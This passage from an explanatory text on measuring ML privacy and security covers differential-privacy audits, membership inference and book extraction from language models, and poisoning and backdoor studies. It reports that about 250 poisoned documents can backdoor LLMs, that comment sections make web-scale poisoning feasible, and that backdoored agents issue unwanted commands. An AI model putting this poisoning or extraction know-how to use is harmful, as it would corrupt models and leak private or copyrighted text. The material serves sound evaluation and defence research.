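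The trainer can protect whole people by grouping each person's records and clipping their combined contribution, but this makes the effective dataset smaller. McKenna and colleagues count their data budget in individuals, so by their measure CheXpert would have 64,540 units instead of 224,316, and the same ε would reduce accuracy more. A clinic should therefore report ε together with the unit it protects, ideally the whole patient.

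### Auditing with a canary

A differential privacy proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit uses a successful attack to find a lower limit. If an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no procedure with ε = 1 could have produced that result.

The auditor inserts a canary, such as a healthy scan with the label "tumour". The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, and flags a model when its loss on the canary is below a threshold. Since the measured rates could be lucky, the auditor uses Clopper–Pearson limits to find the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. Then

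ε ≥ ln((lowest plausible TPR − δ) / highest plausible FPR)

Suppose the clinic independently trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without. The attack flags 100 of the first group and none of the second. Dividing the measured rates would give an infinite ε, but zero false positives in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. With one-sided limits at 95% confidence each, the TPR is at least about 8.5% and the FPR is at most about 0.3%. The ratio is about 28, so ε is at least about 3.3. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.

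The number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can establish. Even a perfect attack, with 1,000 true positives and no false positives, would only show that ε is at least about 5.8. To show this way that ε is at least 8, the clinic would need around 9,000 models without the canary.

### Audits that exposed faulty implementations

If an audit's lower limit is above the claimed ε, either the proof or the code is wrong. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a new training method whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21 and 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits. The canary was a digit with a wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern in the corner. The auditors chose the canary and the loss threshold in separate preliminary runs.

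Tramèr and colleagues then trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without. The attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second, which showed with near certainty that ε was above 2.79. The code had divided by the batch size one time too many when setting the noise, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The method's developers confirmed the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

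An audit of this kind can show that something is wrong, but not where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) built a tool that examines a program's internal steps. It records the random outputs of the noise-adding steps on one dataset and replays them on a second dataset that differs by one record. Any remaining difference in code that should not depend on the data reveals a leak. The tool also checks whether one record can change a calculation by more than the programmer assumed when setting the noise. In 12 open-source libraries, they found 13 violations of the stated guarantees.

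The proof can also describe a slightly different procedure from the one in the code. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) points out that many proofs cover the noisy sum of the gradients but leave out the division by the batch size. Dividing by a number fixed in advance would be harmless, because a later calculation can weaken DP only if it uses the data again. But if the program derives the divisor from the dataset, adding Alice slightly changes both the divisor and the size of the noise. An attacker who sees the noise on thousands of parameters can measure its size precisely enough to notice the change.

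In audits of four published methods, three of which use Meta's popular Opacus library, all four showed more leakage than their stated guarantees allowed. The audits covered single training steps on small datasets, where one record changes the divisor most. The accompanying theoretical analysis suggests the problem can also affect large datasets when the model has many parameters.

### Auditing with a single training run

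Few organisations can train a large model even twice just for an audit. Steinke and colleagues showed how to manage with one run by using many canaries at once:

1. The auditor prepares, say, 5,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The clinic trains one model on its normal data and the chosen canaries.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, such as how much training reduced the loss on it.
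4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower limit on ε.

The conversion uses a limit on how well the auditor can guess the coin flips. If δ is zero, the probability of guessing each one correctly is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. The guesses are not independent, because all the canaries influence the same model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor is no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently correct with that maximum probability. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, an ε of 1 is therefore practically impossible. A positive δ adds a correction to the limit.

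On CIFAR-10, the audits gave lower limits on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models with proven upper limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. These figures assume an auditor who can see every intermediate version of the model and insert arbitrary gradients. Inserting the 5,000 canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. Audits that used only ordinary images and the final model gave weaker limits, particularly when the training data contained many other records.

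Some of the shortfall comes from the audit method and would remain even with a perfect attack. In one simulation, Steinke and colleagues released 100,000 yes-or-no values with added noise, for which the exact ε was 4.38. The best set of guesses was right 1,439 times out of 1,510, yet the audit could only show that ε was at least 2.68.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that one-run audits can miss leakage in three situations: when only a few records are badly exposed, when the procedure rarely produces a revealing output, and when the effects of different records interfere with each other. They consider interference the main obstacle. Suppose a procedure publishes only whether the number of HIV-positive patients is odd or even. Someone who knows every patient's status except Alice's can work hers out exactly, but a one-run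 auditor randomises all the records at once and so can only guess. An audit with many runs can hold the other records fixed, so with the right datasets and enough runs, its estimate can get as close to the true ε as the auditor likes.

Later work recovers some of the lost precision. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that sorts the canaries into small groups and trains on one random canary from each. The auditor then guesses which canary was used from each group, which gives better estimates of ε. *UniAud* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of one-run audits to dependence among the audit records, both during training and when the auditor guesses.

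*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores as numbers instead of reducing each to a yes or no. For an auditor who can see the training process, the combined score approximately follows a normal curve, and the lower limit on ε becomes tighter. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), which studies how to design canaries for one-run audits, explains a related improvement in which the auditor first estimates the leakage as the distance between two normal curves, like Alice's two curves in the LiRA example, and then converts that distance into ε.

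All of these audits need the trainer's cooperation, since somebody has to randomise the data before training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes auditing a finished model with known members and non-members, and compares this to an observational study rather than a randomised trial. Members and non-members may differ in other ways, such as age or date of admission, so the auditor must correct for those differences before attributing any remaining difference to leakage.

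### What a gap between the limits can mean

If the clinic proves an ε of 8 and its audit finds at least 3.5, the true value is between the two, provided the proof and the code are correct. The gap may come from a weak attack, a poorly chosen canary or too few runs, in which case a better audit would narrow it. The proof may also overstate the leakage because its accounting is loose. A tighter proof could then lower the proven ε without any change to the model.

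Under the assumptions of the standard proof for DP-SGD, loose accounting now seems to explain little of the gap between the proven ε and audit results. Modi and colleagues report that the strongest audits come within about 30% of the proven ε. In some of these audits, the attacker sees all intermediate models and controls the canary's gradients, as the proof allows.

A real outsider can do neither if the clinic computes its own gradients and releases only the final model. The guarantee may then be stronger than the proof shows, and theorists have confirmed this in some cases. But the clinic cannot rely on this, because researchers have obtained nearly tight audits from the final model alone, including with an ordinary image as the canary.

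Modi and colleagues also showed that a low audit result can mislead. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes records that appear to be outliers under the current model. The filter judges each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so the proven ε stays the same. Accuracy hardly changed, but the lower limits from a wide range of audits fell to around zero. They conclude that either the true leakage is much smaller than the proof allows or current audits fail to detect it.

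The second explanation deserves at least as much weight. Canaries are usually mislabelled or unusual records, which the filter is built to remove, so an audit may find nothing because the canary never influenced the model. Modi and colleagues designed canaries to get past the filter, and the lower limits still fell, though not always to zero. The filter may well make real attacks harder, but a patient whose record stays in the training data has only the original ε as a guarantee.

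## Memorisation and membership in language models

The clinic can count its patients, so it knows exactly which records its diagnosis model trained on, but text has no natural unit like a patient record. Suppose dozens of newspapers print a news agency's story about a hospital closure, each with small edits. A developer collects ten of these versions from the web and trains a language model on them. A tester then checks an eleventh version, which differs from each of the ten by a few words. Under the usual definition, this version is a non-member, although the model trained on nearly every sentence in it.

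### Edited copies and single passes

Texts outside a training set normally share some word sequences with texts inside it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured this overlap in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article from outside the training set also occurred inside it. The average was 41% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for computer code.

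They also edited texts that a model had trained on and ran a loss-threshold attack on them, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members as members. After they replaced a single token with a random one, the attack flagged none of the edited texts. After they replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, it flagged 2.3% to 2.5%. The attack was therefore less likely to flag the edited texts than texts the model had never trained on, probably because automatic substitutions make sentences slightly odd and raise the loss. A newspaper editor would write more natural sentences, but a "non-member" result for the eleventh version would still be weak evidence that the model had learned nothing from the story.

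Edited copies of a passage can also add to how strongly a model memorises it. In experiments with artificial passages, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.59 for a passage with one copy in the training data and 0.90 for a passage with ten identical copies. With ten copies, the AUC was still 0.87 when four tokens differed from copy to copy, and 0.68 when about a third of the tokens were replaced. Developers often remove exact duplicates before training, but this could miss ten lightly edited versions of the hospital story, which could be almost as detectable as ten identical ones. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether "membership" refers to one exact wording, to the story in any version, or to the facts in it.

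The test is harder still in practice because developers usually make only about one pass through the data during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, so each text has little chance to affect the model. Duan and colleagues found that attack success rose roughly in line with the number of passes. LiRA is also impractical for most researchers because it needs many shadow models, and few can afford to pretrain even one large language model. Most attacks therefore use signals that don't require shadow models, such as the loss itself, the loss divided by the size of the compressed text, or the probabilities of the least likely tokens.

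### How dates produced false successes

In 2024, Duan and colleagues tried five membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, and no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except computer code. Other researchers were reporting AUCs above 0.7 at the time, often using texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members.

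Duan and colleagues reproduced this set-up with Wikipedia. They kept members from before March 2020 but replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, and the AUC of one attack on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model was the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the choice of non-members. New events and vocabulary make recent articles harder to predict, whether or not the model memorised the old ones.

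A blind test, which guesses membership from the text alone without querying the model, exposes this flaw. It can't beat chance if members and non-members come from the same population, so a better result means the two groups differ in some way unrelated to the model. An ordinary attack may be exploiting the same difference.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran blind tests, which have no access to the model, on eight published benchmarks and beat the best reported attack on every one. On WikiMIA, which separates Wikipedia pages by date, a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best attack with access to a model. Even a rule that simply flagged a text if the latest date in it was before 2023 identified 52.3%.

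Narrowing the gap between the dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with those from March 2023. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and its name was about 25 times as common in the March papers.

Removing duplicates can also create a difference between members and non-members, as *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. If a rare document has two copies, the filter deletes one when both are in the training set but keeps both when they are in the test set, because it compares test texts only with the training set. To avoid this, *CheckMIABench* takes an intermediate version of Pythia and treats texts that came before that point in the shuffled training order as members and later texts as non-members.

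Blind tests on this split had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard errors were about 0.013, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

More recent results are somewhat higher. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of fully open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality, and a blind test had an average AUC of 0.50. The best attacks averaged 0.68. One of these, which divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, averaged 0.59 on pretraining text and 0.78 on data from a later stage of training, mainly because curated maths problems were much easier to detect. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members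 moved AUCs by up to 0.42.

Even 0.68 may be too high, because Shi and colleagues kept only non-members that shared few long word sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that a similar filter raised the AUC of one attack on biomedical papers from 0.51 to 0.79, because it selects non-members with unusual wording. Matching word frequencies may not fully correct for this selection, and a blind test based on word counts may not detect it.

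### LiRA on pretrained language models

These weak results could mean that pretrained models leak little, or that the attacks used too little compute to detect the leakage. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this by training the shadow models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025, later retitled *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*). They pretrained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

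Each model was trained on a random half of a fixed pool of texts, so members and non-members came from the same population and an attack could not use dates to tell them apart. The researchers ran LiRA, which compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of shadow models trained with and without that text. They used 128 shadow models per attack because using 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

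The table shows results for models trained in a typical way, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat chance on every model, but its AUC never reached 0.7. The near-chance results from 2024 were therefore partly due to weak attacks, although LiRA, a much stronger attack, didn't reveal dramatic leakage either.

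The larger models in the table also had more training data, so the effect of size is difficult to isolate. Hayes and colleagues gave every model the same 8.3 million texts and found that larger models leaked more. They don't have a firm explanation for the sharp drop at 489 million parameters.

Membership inference attacks had higher AUCs against models trained in less typical ways. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its training data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Extra passes didn't always help an attacker who needs near-certainty, because the true positive rate at very low false positive rates was sometimes lower after later passes.

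Texts seen late in training were easier to identify than those seen early, and the most exposed texts tended to be long. The hospital story's exposure could therefore depend on when it appeared in training. The experiments are the best available guide to how well attacks that need less compute could do on models of this size, but production models are far larger and often train on selected texts more than once.

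### Memorisation as a causal effect

Hayes and colleagues could randomise membership because they trained every model themselves. Someone who tests a finished model usually has to work with whatever members and non-members are available. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat such a test as an observational study, as *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* does. In their framework, the treatment is including a text in the training data, and the outcome is the score an attack gives that text. Each text has two potential scores, Y(1) if the model trained on it and Y(0) if it did not, and

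average memorisation = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

A tester can observe only one of the two scores for a given model. If the tester trains a new model for each randomly included text, the experiment resembles a randomised trial. If the tester trains a single model on many randomly chosen texts, as in one-run audits, the texts can interfere with each other. With a finished model, nobody randomised which texts were included, so other differences between texts, such as their dates, can also distort the result.

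Even and colleagues use weighting to correct for differences between members and non-members. They train a classifier to estimate π, the probability that a text with given features is a member. In the simplest version, each non-member gets a weight of π/(1 − π), so non-members that resemble members count for more.

Suppose a tester has 100 member stories, 80 old and 20 recent, and 100 non-member stories, 20 old and 80 recent. Without training on them, the model gives old stories a score of 0.60 and recent ones 0.40, and training on a story adds 0.05. The members average 0.61 and the non-members 0.44, so training appears to have an effect of 0.17. An old story has a probability π of 0.8 of being a member, so each old non-member gets a weight of 4, and each recent one gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted average for non-members is then 0.56, which leaves the true effect of 0.05.

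To test the method on a language model, the researchers fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, a loss attack had an AUC above 0.95. The correction lowered the AUC to about 0.6, close to the result with unused Biden-era titles as non-members. On a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correction removed most of the apparent leakage for scientific papers and computer code.

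The method doesn't require retraining, but it assumes that every kind of member has some comparable non-members. If all the members are from 2020 and all the non-members from 2026, there may be nothing suitable to reweight. It also assumes that the classifier picks up the differences that affect the score. The result is an average over many texts, so it can't show whether the model was trained on a particular story.

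The causal view does help with the reprinted story, because the tester must specify the treatment, which could be adding one more version or adding all of them. As with Alice's duplicated record, adding one version can have almost no effect even when adding all of them has a large effect.

### The probability of extracting a passage

The usual test for extraction splits a training passage into a 50-token prompt and the 50 tokens that follow and checks whether the model continues the prompt word for word. Many developers generate the continuation by taking the most likely token at every step, which gives a single yes-or-no result for each passage.

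Real services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the probability *p* that one attempt produces the exact continuation. To calculate *p*, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the continuation's tokens, each given everything before it. If a continuation has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, *p* is about 0.5%. The calculation takes one pass through the passage and doesn't require generating any text.

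The probability of getting the passage at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The 16.2% comes from a real passage that the yes-or-no test missed. The model ranked the correct token first at every step except one, where it ranked second. A program that always takes the top token picks the wrong one at that step and never returns to the passage, while a user who samples repeatedly would need about six attempts on average to reproduce it.

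Personal data shows the same pattern. On 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the yes-or-no test extracted 1.3% from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the figure was 9.04% with unlimited attempts. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Phone numbers were also easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data. An attacker can test a phone or card number by trying it, so one correct number among many wrong ones may be enough.

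With enough attempts, a model might produce a text by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails that were not in the training data. In 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails, which were in the training data.

### Whole books

Average extraction rates can hide texts that a model has memorised almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 tokens of the book.

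Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from a collection of books. However, passages with an extraction probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection. Passages with an extraction probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and the model generated nearly the whole book when prompted with its first few words.

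As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the training cutoff. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to their minimum probability of 0.1%.

Production models have safeguards against reproducing such text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four production models in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Settings differed between the models, so these figures can't be used to rank their overall risk. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

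Measures that require an exact match can miss much of the extraction risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage from the novel *Orlando*. Llama 2 70B had a 0.07% probability of producing the passage exactly, but a 41% probability of producing a version within five edits of it. A model trained on ten versions of the hospital story might produce a blend that matches none of them exactly.

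### When the two measures disagree

A membership test can detect a small change in probability that is useless for extraction. Suppose training on a 50-token passage raises the probability of each token from 10% to 12%. The whole passage becomes about 9,000 times as likely, and an attacker with good shadow models might detect the difference. But the chance of generating the passage in one attempt is still about 1 in 10^46.

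In LiRA experiments by Hayes and colleagues on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores were in its training data. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and membership scores did not correlate with extractability. A low extraction rate is therefore poor evidence that a model would resist membership inference.

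A model can reproduce passages from a book it was not trained on if those passages also appear elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on one such book. They could extract only famous quotations, including parts of the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had almost certainly learned from other sources. A membership test should correctly classify the book as a non-member.

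The hospital story can produce the same result even when the tester's copy is a member. The model may have learned the story equally well from the other nine versions, so LiRA would detect almost no effect from that copy. A long extracted passage is strong evidence that the training data contained the text in some form, but it doesn't show which copy the developer used.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning often leaks more than pretraining because the dataset is smaller and developers may train on it several times. An attacker may also be able to download the base model and use it for comparison instead of training shadow models.

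*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines the positions where a model's top prediction is wrong. If the model was trained on the text, the correct token still tends to have a raised probability there. On Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on news articles, the attack identified 46.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 15.8% for earlier work. Attacks on pretrained models rarely reach a rate close to this.

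The success of membership inference still depends on the data. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.2 3B on two medical datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, a simple loss attack identified 25.6% of members in a set of medical instructions but only 2.8% in a set of healthcare texts. A new attack identified 53.8% of members in the first set. Blind tests identified only 1.0% and 1.4% of members in the two sets, so differences in vocabulary don't explain the results.

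Fine-tuning can also expose text from pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and then tested them on 51 books by other authors. Across these and similar experiments with a single author, the models reproduced 2.5 to over 15 times as much of each book, in runs of at least five words, as the standard GPT-4o did. Runs that short can occur by chance, and a model that has learned to write like a novelist may produce more of them, so the researchers also counted runs of over 20 words. If the clinic fine-tunes a language model on its discharge letters, it should test whether the model leaks the base model's training text as well as the letters.

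## Measuring poisoning, evasion and model theft

A model can be insecure even if its training records stay private. An attacker might make the clinic's model miss tumours, or copy the whole model, without learning anything about Alice. Testers measure these risks by running attacks, as they do for membership inference, but the results depend heavily on how much they let the attacker do.

### Success at a given budget

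A security test starts with the attacker's goal, such as getting the model to label a scan healthy when it shows a tumour. The tester also has to specify the attacker's access and budget. In a poisoning test, the budget is the number of training records the attacker controls. In an evasion test, it is the size of the change to the input, and in a theft test, it is usually the number of queries. Repeating the attack at several budgets gives a curve of attack success against budget.

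Suppose the clinic is choosing between two tumour detectors. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the budget is the most an attacker may change any pixel.

| Largest change to any pixel | Attack success, model A | Attack success, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 15% | 22% |
| 8 | 60% | 30% |
| 16 | 98% | 45% |

Model A is safer against changes of up to 4, and model B is safer against changes of 8 or more. Each vendor could truthfully advertise the lower attack success rate by choosing which budget to report. The clinic has to decide which budgets are realistic for its own service. Large changes might give the attacker away if a radiologist also looks at every scan, but otherwise the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small.

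How much data an attacker can realistically poison often depends on their access. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research on backdoors assumes an outsider who can poison perhaps 5% of the data without alerting the developer. A malicious developer could poison all of it, so a defence that works at 5% may be useless against a model from an untrusted publisher.

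### Measures for poisoning and backdoors

For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. Testers leave out inputs for which that output would be correct. They should also run the triggered inputs through an unpoisoned model. If that model classifies 4% of triggered tumour scans as healthy, the backdoor didn't cause those errors.

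The loss of normal accuracy is the accuracy of a cleanly trained model minus that of the poisoned model, both on ordinary inputs. Someone trying to ruin the service wants this loss to be large, while someone planting a backdoor wants it close to zero, because a drop from 85% to 84.8% would not worry the clinic. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) separates the two measures by testing each model on an untouched set of images and on a second set with the trigger added, with 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data poisoned.

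Researchers usually state the poisoning budget as a share of the training data. In *CIS-BA* (2025), for example, the success of a backdoor in an object detector rises with the poisoned share and levels off above 0.9%, while normal detection stays stable. But a share means little unless the reader knows which data it refers to. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% from poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. The training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were of this kind, so the attack poisoned 90 records, or 0.4% of the whole set.

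### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data. If they do, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

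The researchers pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

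The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The number needed stayed about the same across model sizes, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest one.

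Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With all three datasets, the attack's success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In other tests they measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often a model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase that only resembles the trigger. A high value means users are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident, which also makes the backdoor harder to discover.

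The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Even in the German test, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

The study also didn't show that a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. When the researchers fine-tuned poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same kind of training reduced it almost to zero in a Pythia model. However, these examples targeted exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced, which a real developer may not know.

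For attackers who only want to make a model worse, the share does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text. With ε as the corrupted share, the results approximately followed

relative increase in perplexity = *C* × ε^*a*

A standard smooth model of training predicts an exponent *a* of 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. An estimate from a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one.

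### Follow-up studies in 2026

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a different backdoor in 161 fine-tuning runs. It also found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that the amount of clean data can matter too, and that adding more can unexpectedly make poisoning more effective. They tried to make a model answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never did so. When they added 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were.

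They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every training example contains the name, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the name rather than to the task. This doesn't contradict the 250-document study, in which clean text always vastly outnumbered the poison. But it means that a tester who trains a model only on suspicious records could wrongly clear them, and that a poisoning budget should give the numbers of both poisoned and clean records.

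Whether backdoors survive later training depends on the behaviour and the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of models' pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued an unwanted command on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate for the weaker trigger was 1.4%. The 250-document result therefore does not hold for this behaviour.

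These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, because a deployed model would receive the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the reported rate would be 81%, so readers can't compare these rates with single-attempt rates from other studies.

Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size, from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 93% at 4 billion for the stronger trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend after fine-tuning on clean data. Their poison had no trigger and made models favour one company over a rival. Before fine-tuning, it shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After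 fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 points in the largest. The two studies measured different behaviours and used different fine-tuning data, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how many web pages an attacker would have to try to poison, since much of what people post on the web never gets into a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. When they simulated adding text there, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use to select training data. The product of these rates is about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into the training data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The researchers' own range is 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automation.

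The usual data filters seem to remove poisoned and clean data at similar rates. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned data and their clean counterparts through such filters, and the share that survived differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

### Robust accuracy and certified radius

For evasion, the main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly no matter how the attacker changes them within the budget. If *C* is the classifier, δ the change and ε the budget, an input *x* counts only if

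*C*(*x* + δ) = correct label, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a measure of size, which could be the largest change to any pixel, as in the earlier table, or the combined change across all pixels. Results for one measure are not comparable with results for the other.

Testers can't try every possible change to a scan, so they look for an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound by searching for changes that fool the model. Suppose the clinic's model classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, and an attack with a budget of 4 fools it on 300 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%. It could be lower, because a better attack might fool the model on more scans.

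A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change up to a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the model's answer for a particular input. If 450 of the 1,000 scans are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least 4, robust accuracy is at least 45%. Another 150 scans survived the attack but lack this guarantee, so a stronger attack might still succeed on them. Robust accuracy is therefore between 45% and 60%. Leakage can be bounded similarly, with audits giving a lower bound and proofs of differential privacy an upper bound.

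The simplest certificates use a proven limit on how fast the model's scores can change as its input changes. Suppose the score for "tumour" is 6 points higher than the score for "healthy", and a proof shows that each unit of change to the input can close the gap by at most 2 points. Then no change smaller than 3 units can flip the diagnosis, so the certified radius is 3. If the best available proof only gave a limit of 4 points per unit, the certified radius would be 1.5 for the same model. A small certified radius may therefore reflect a weak proof rather than a fragile model.

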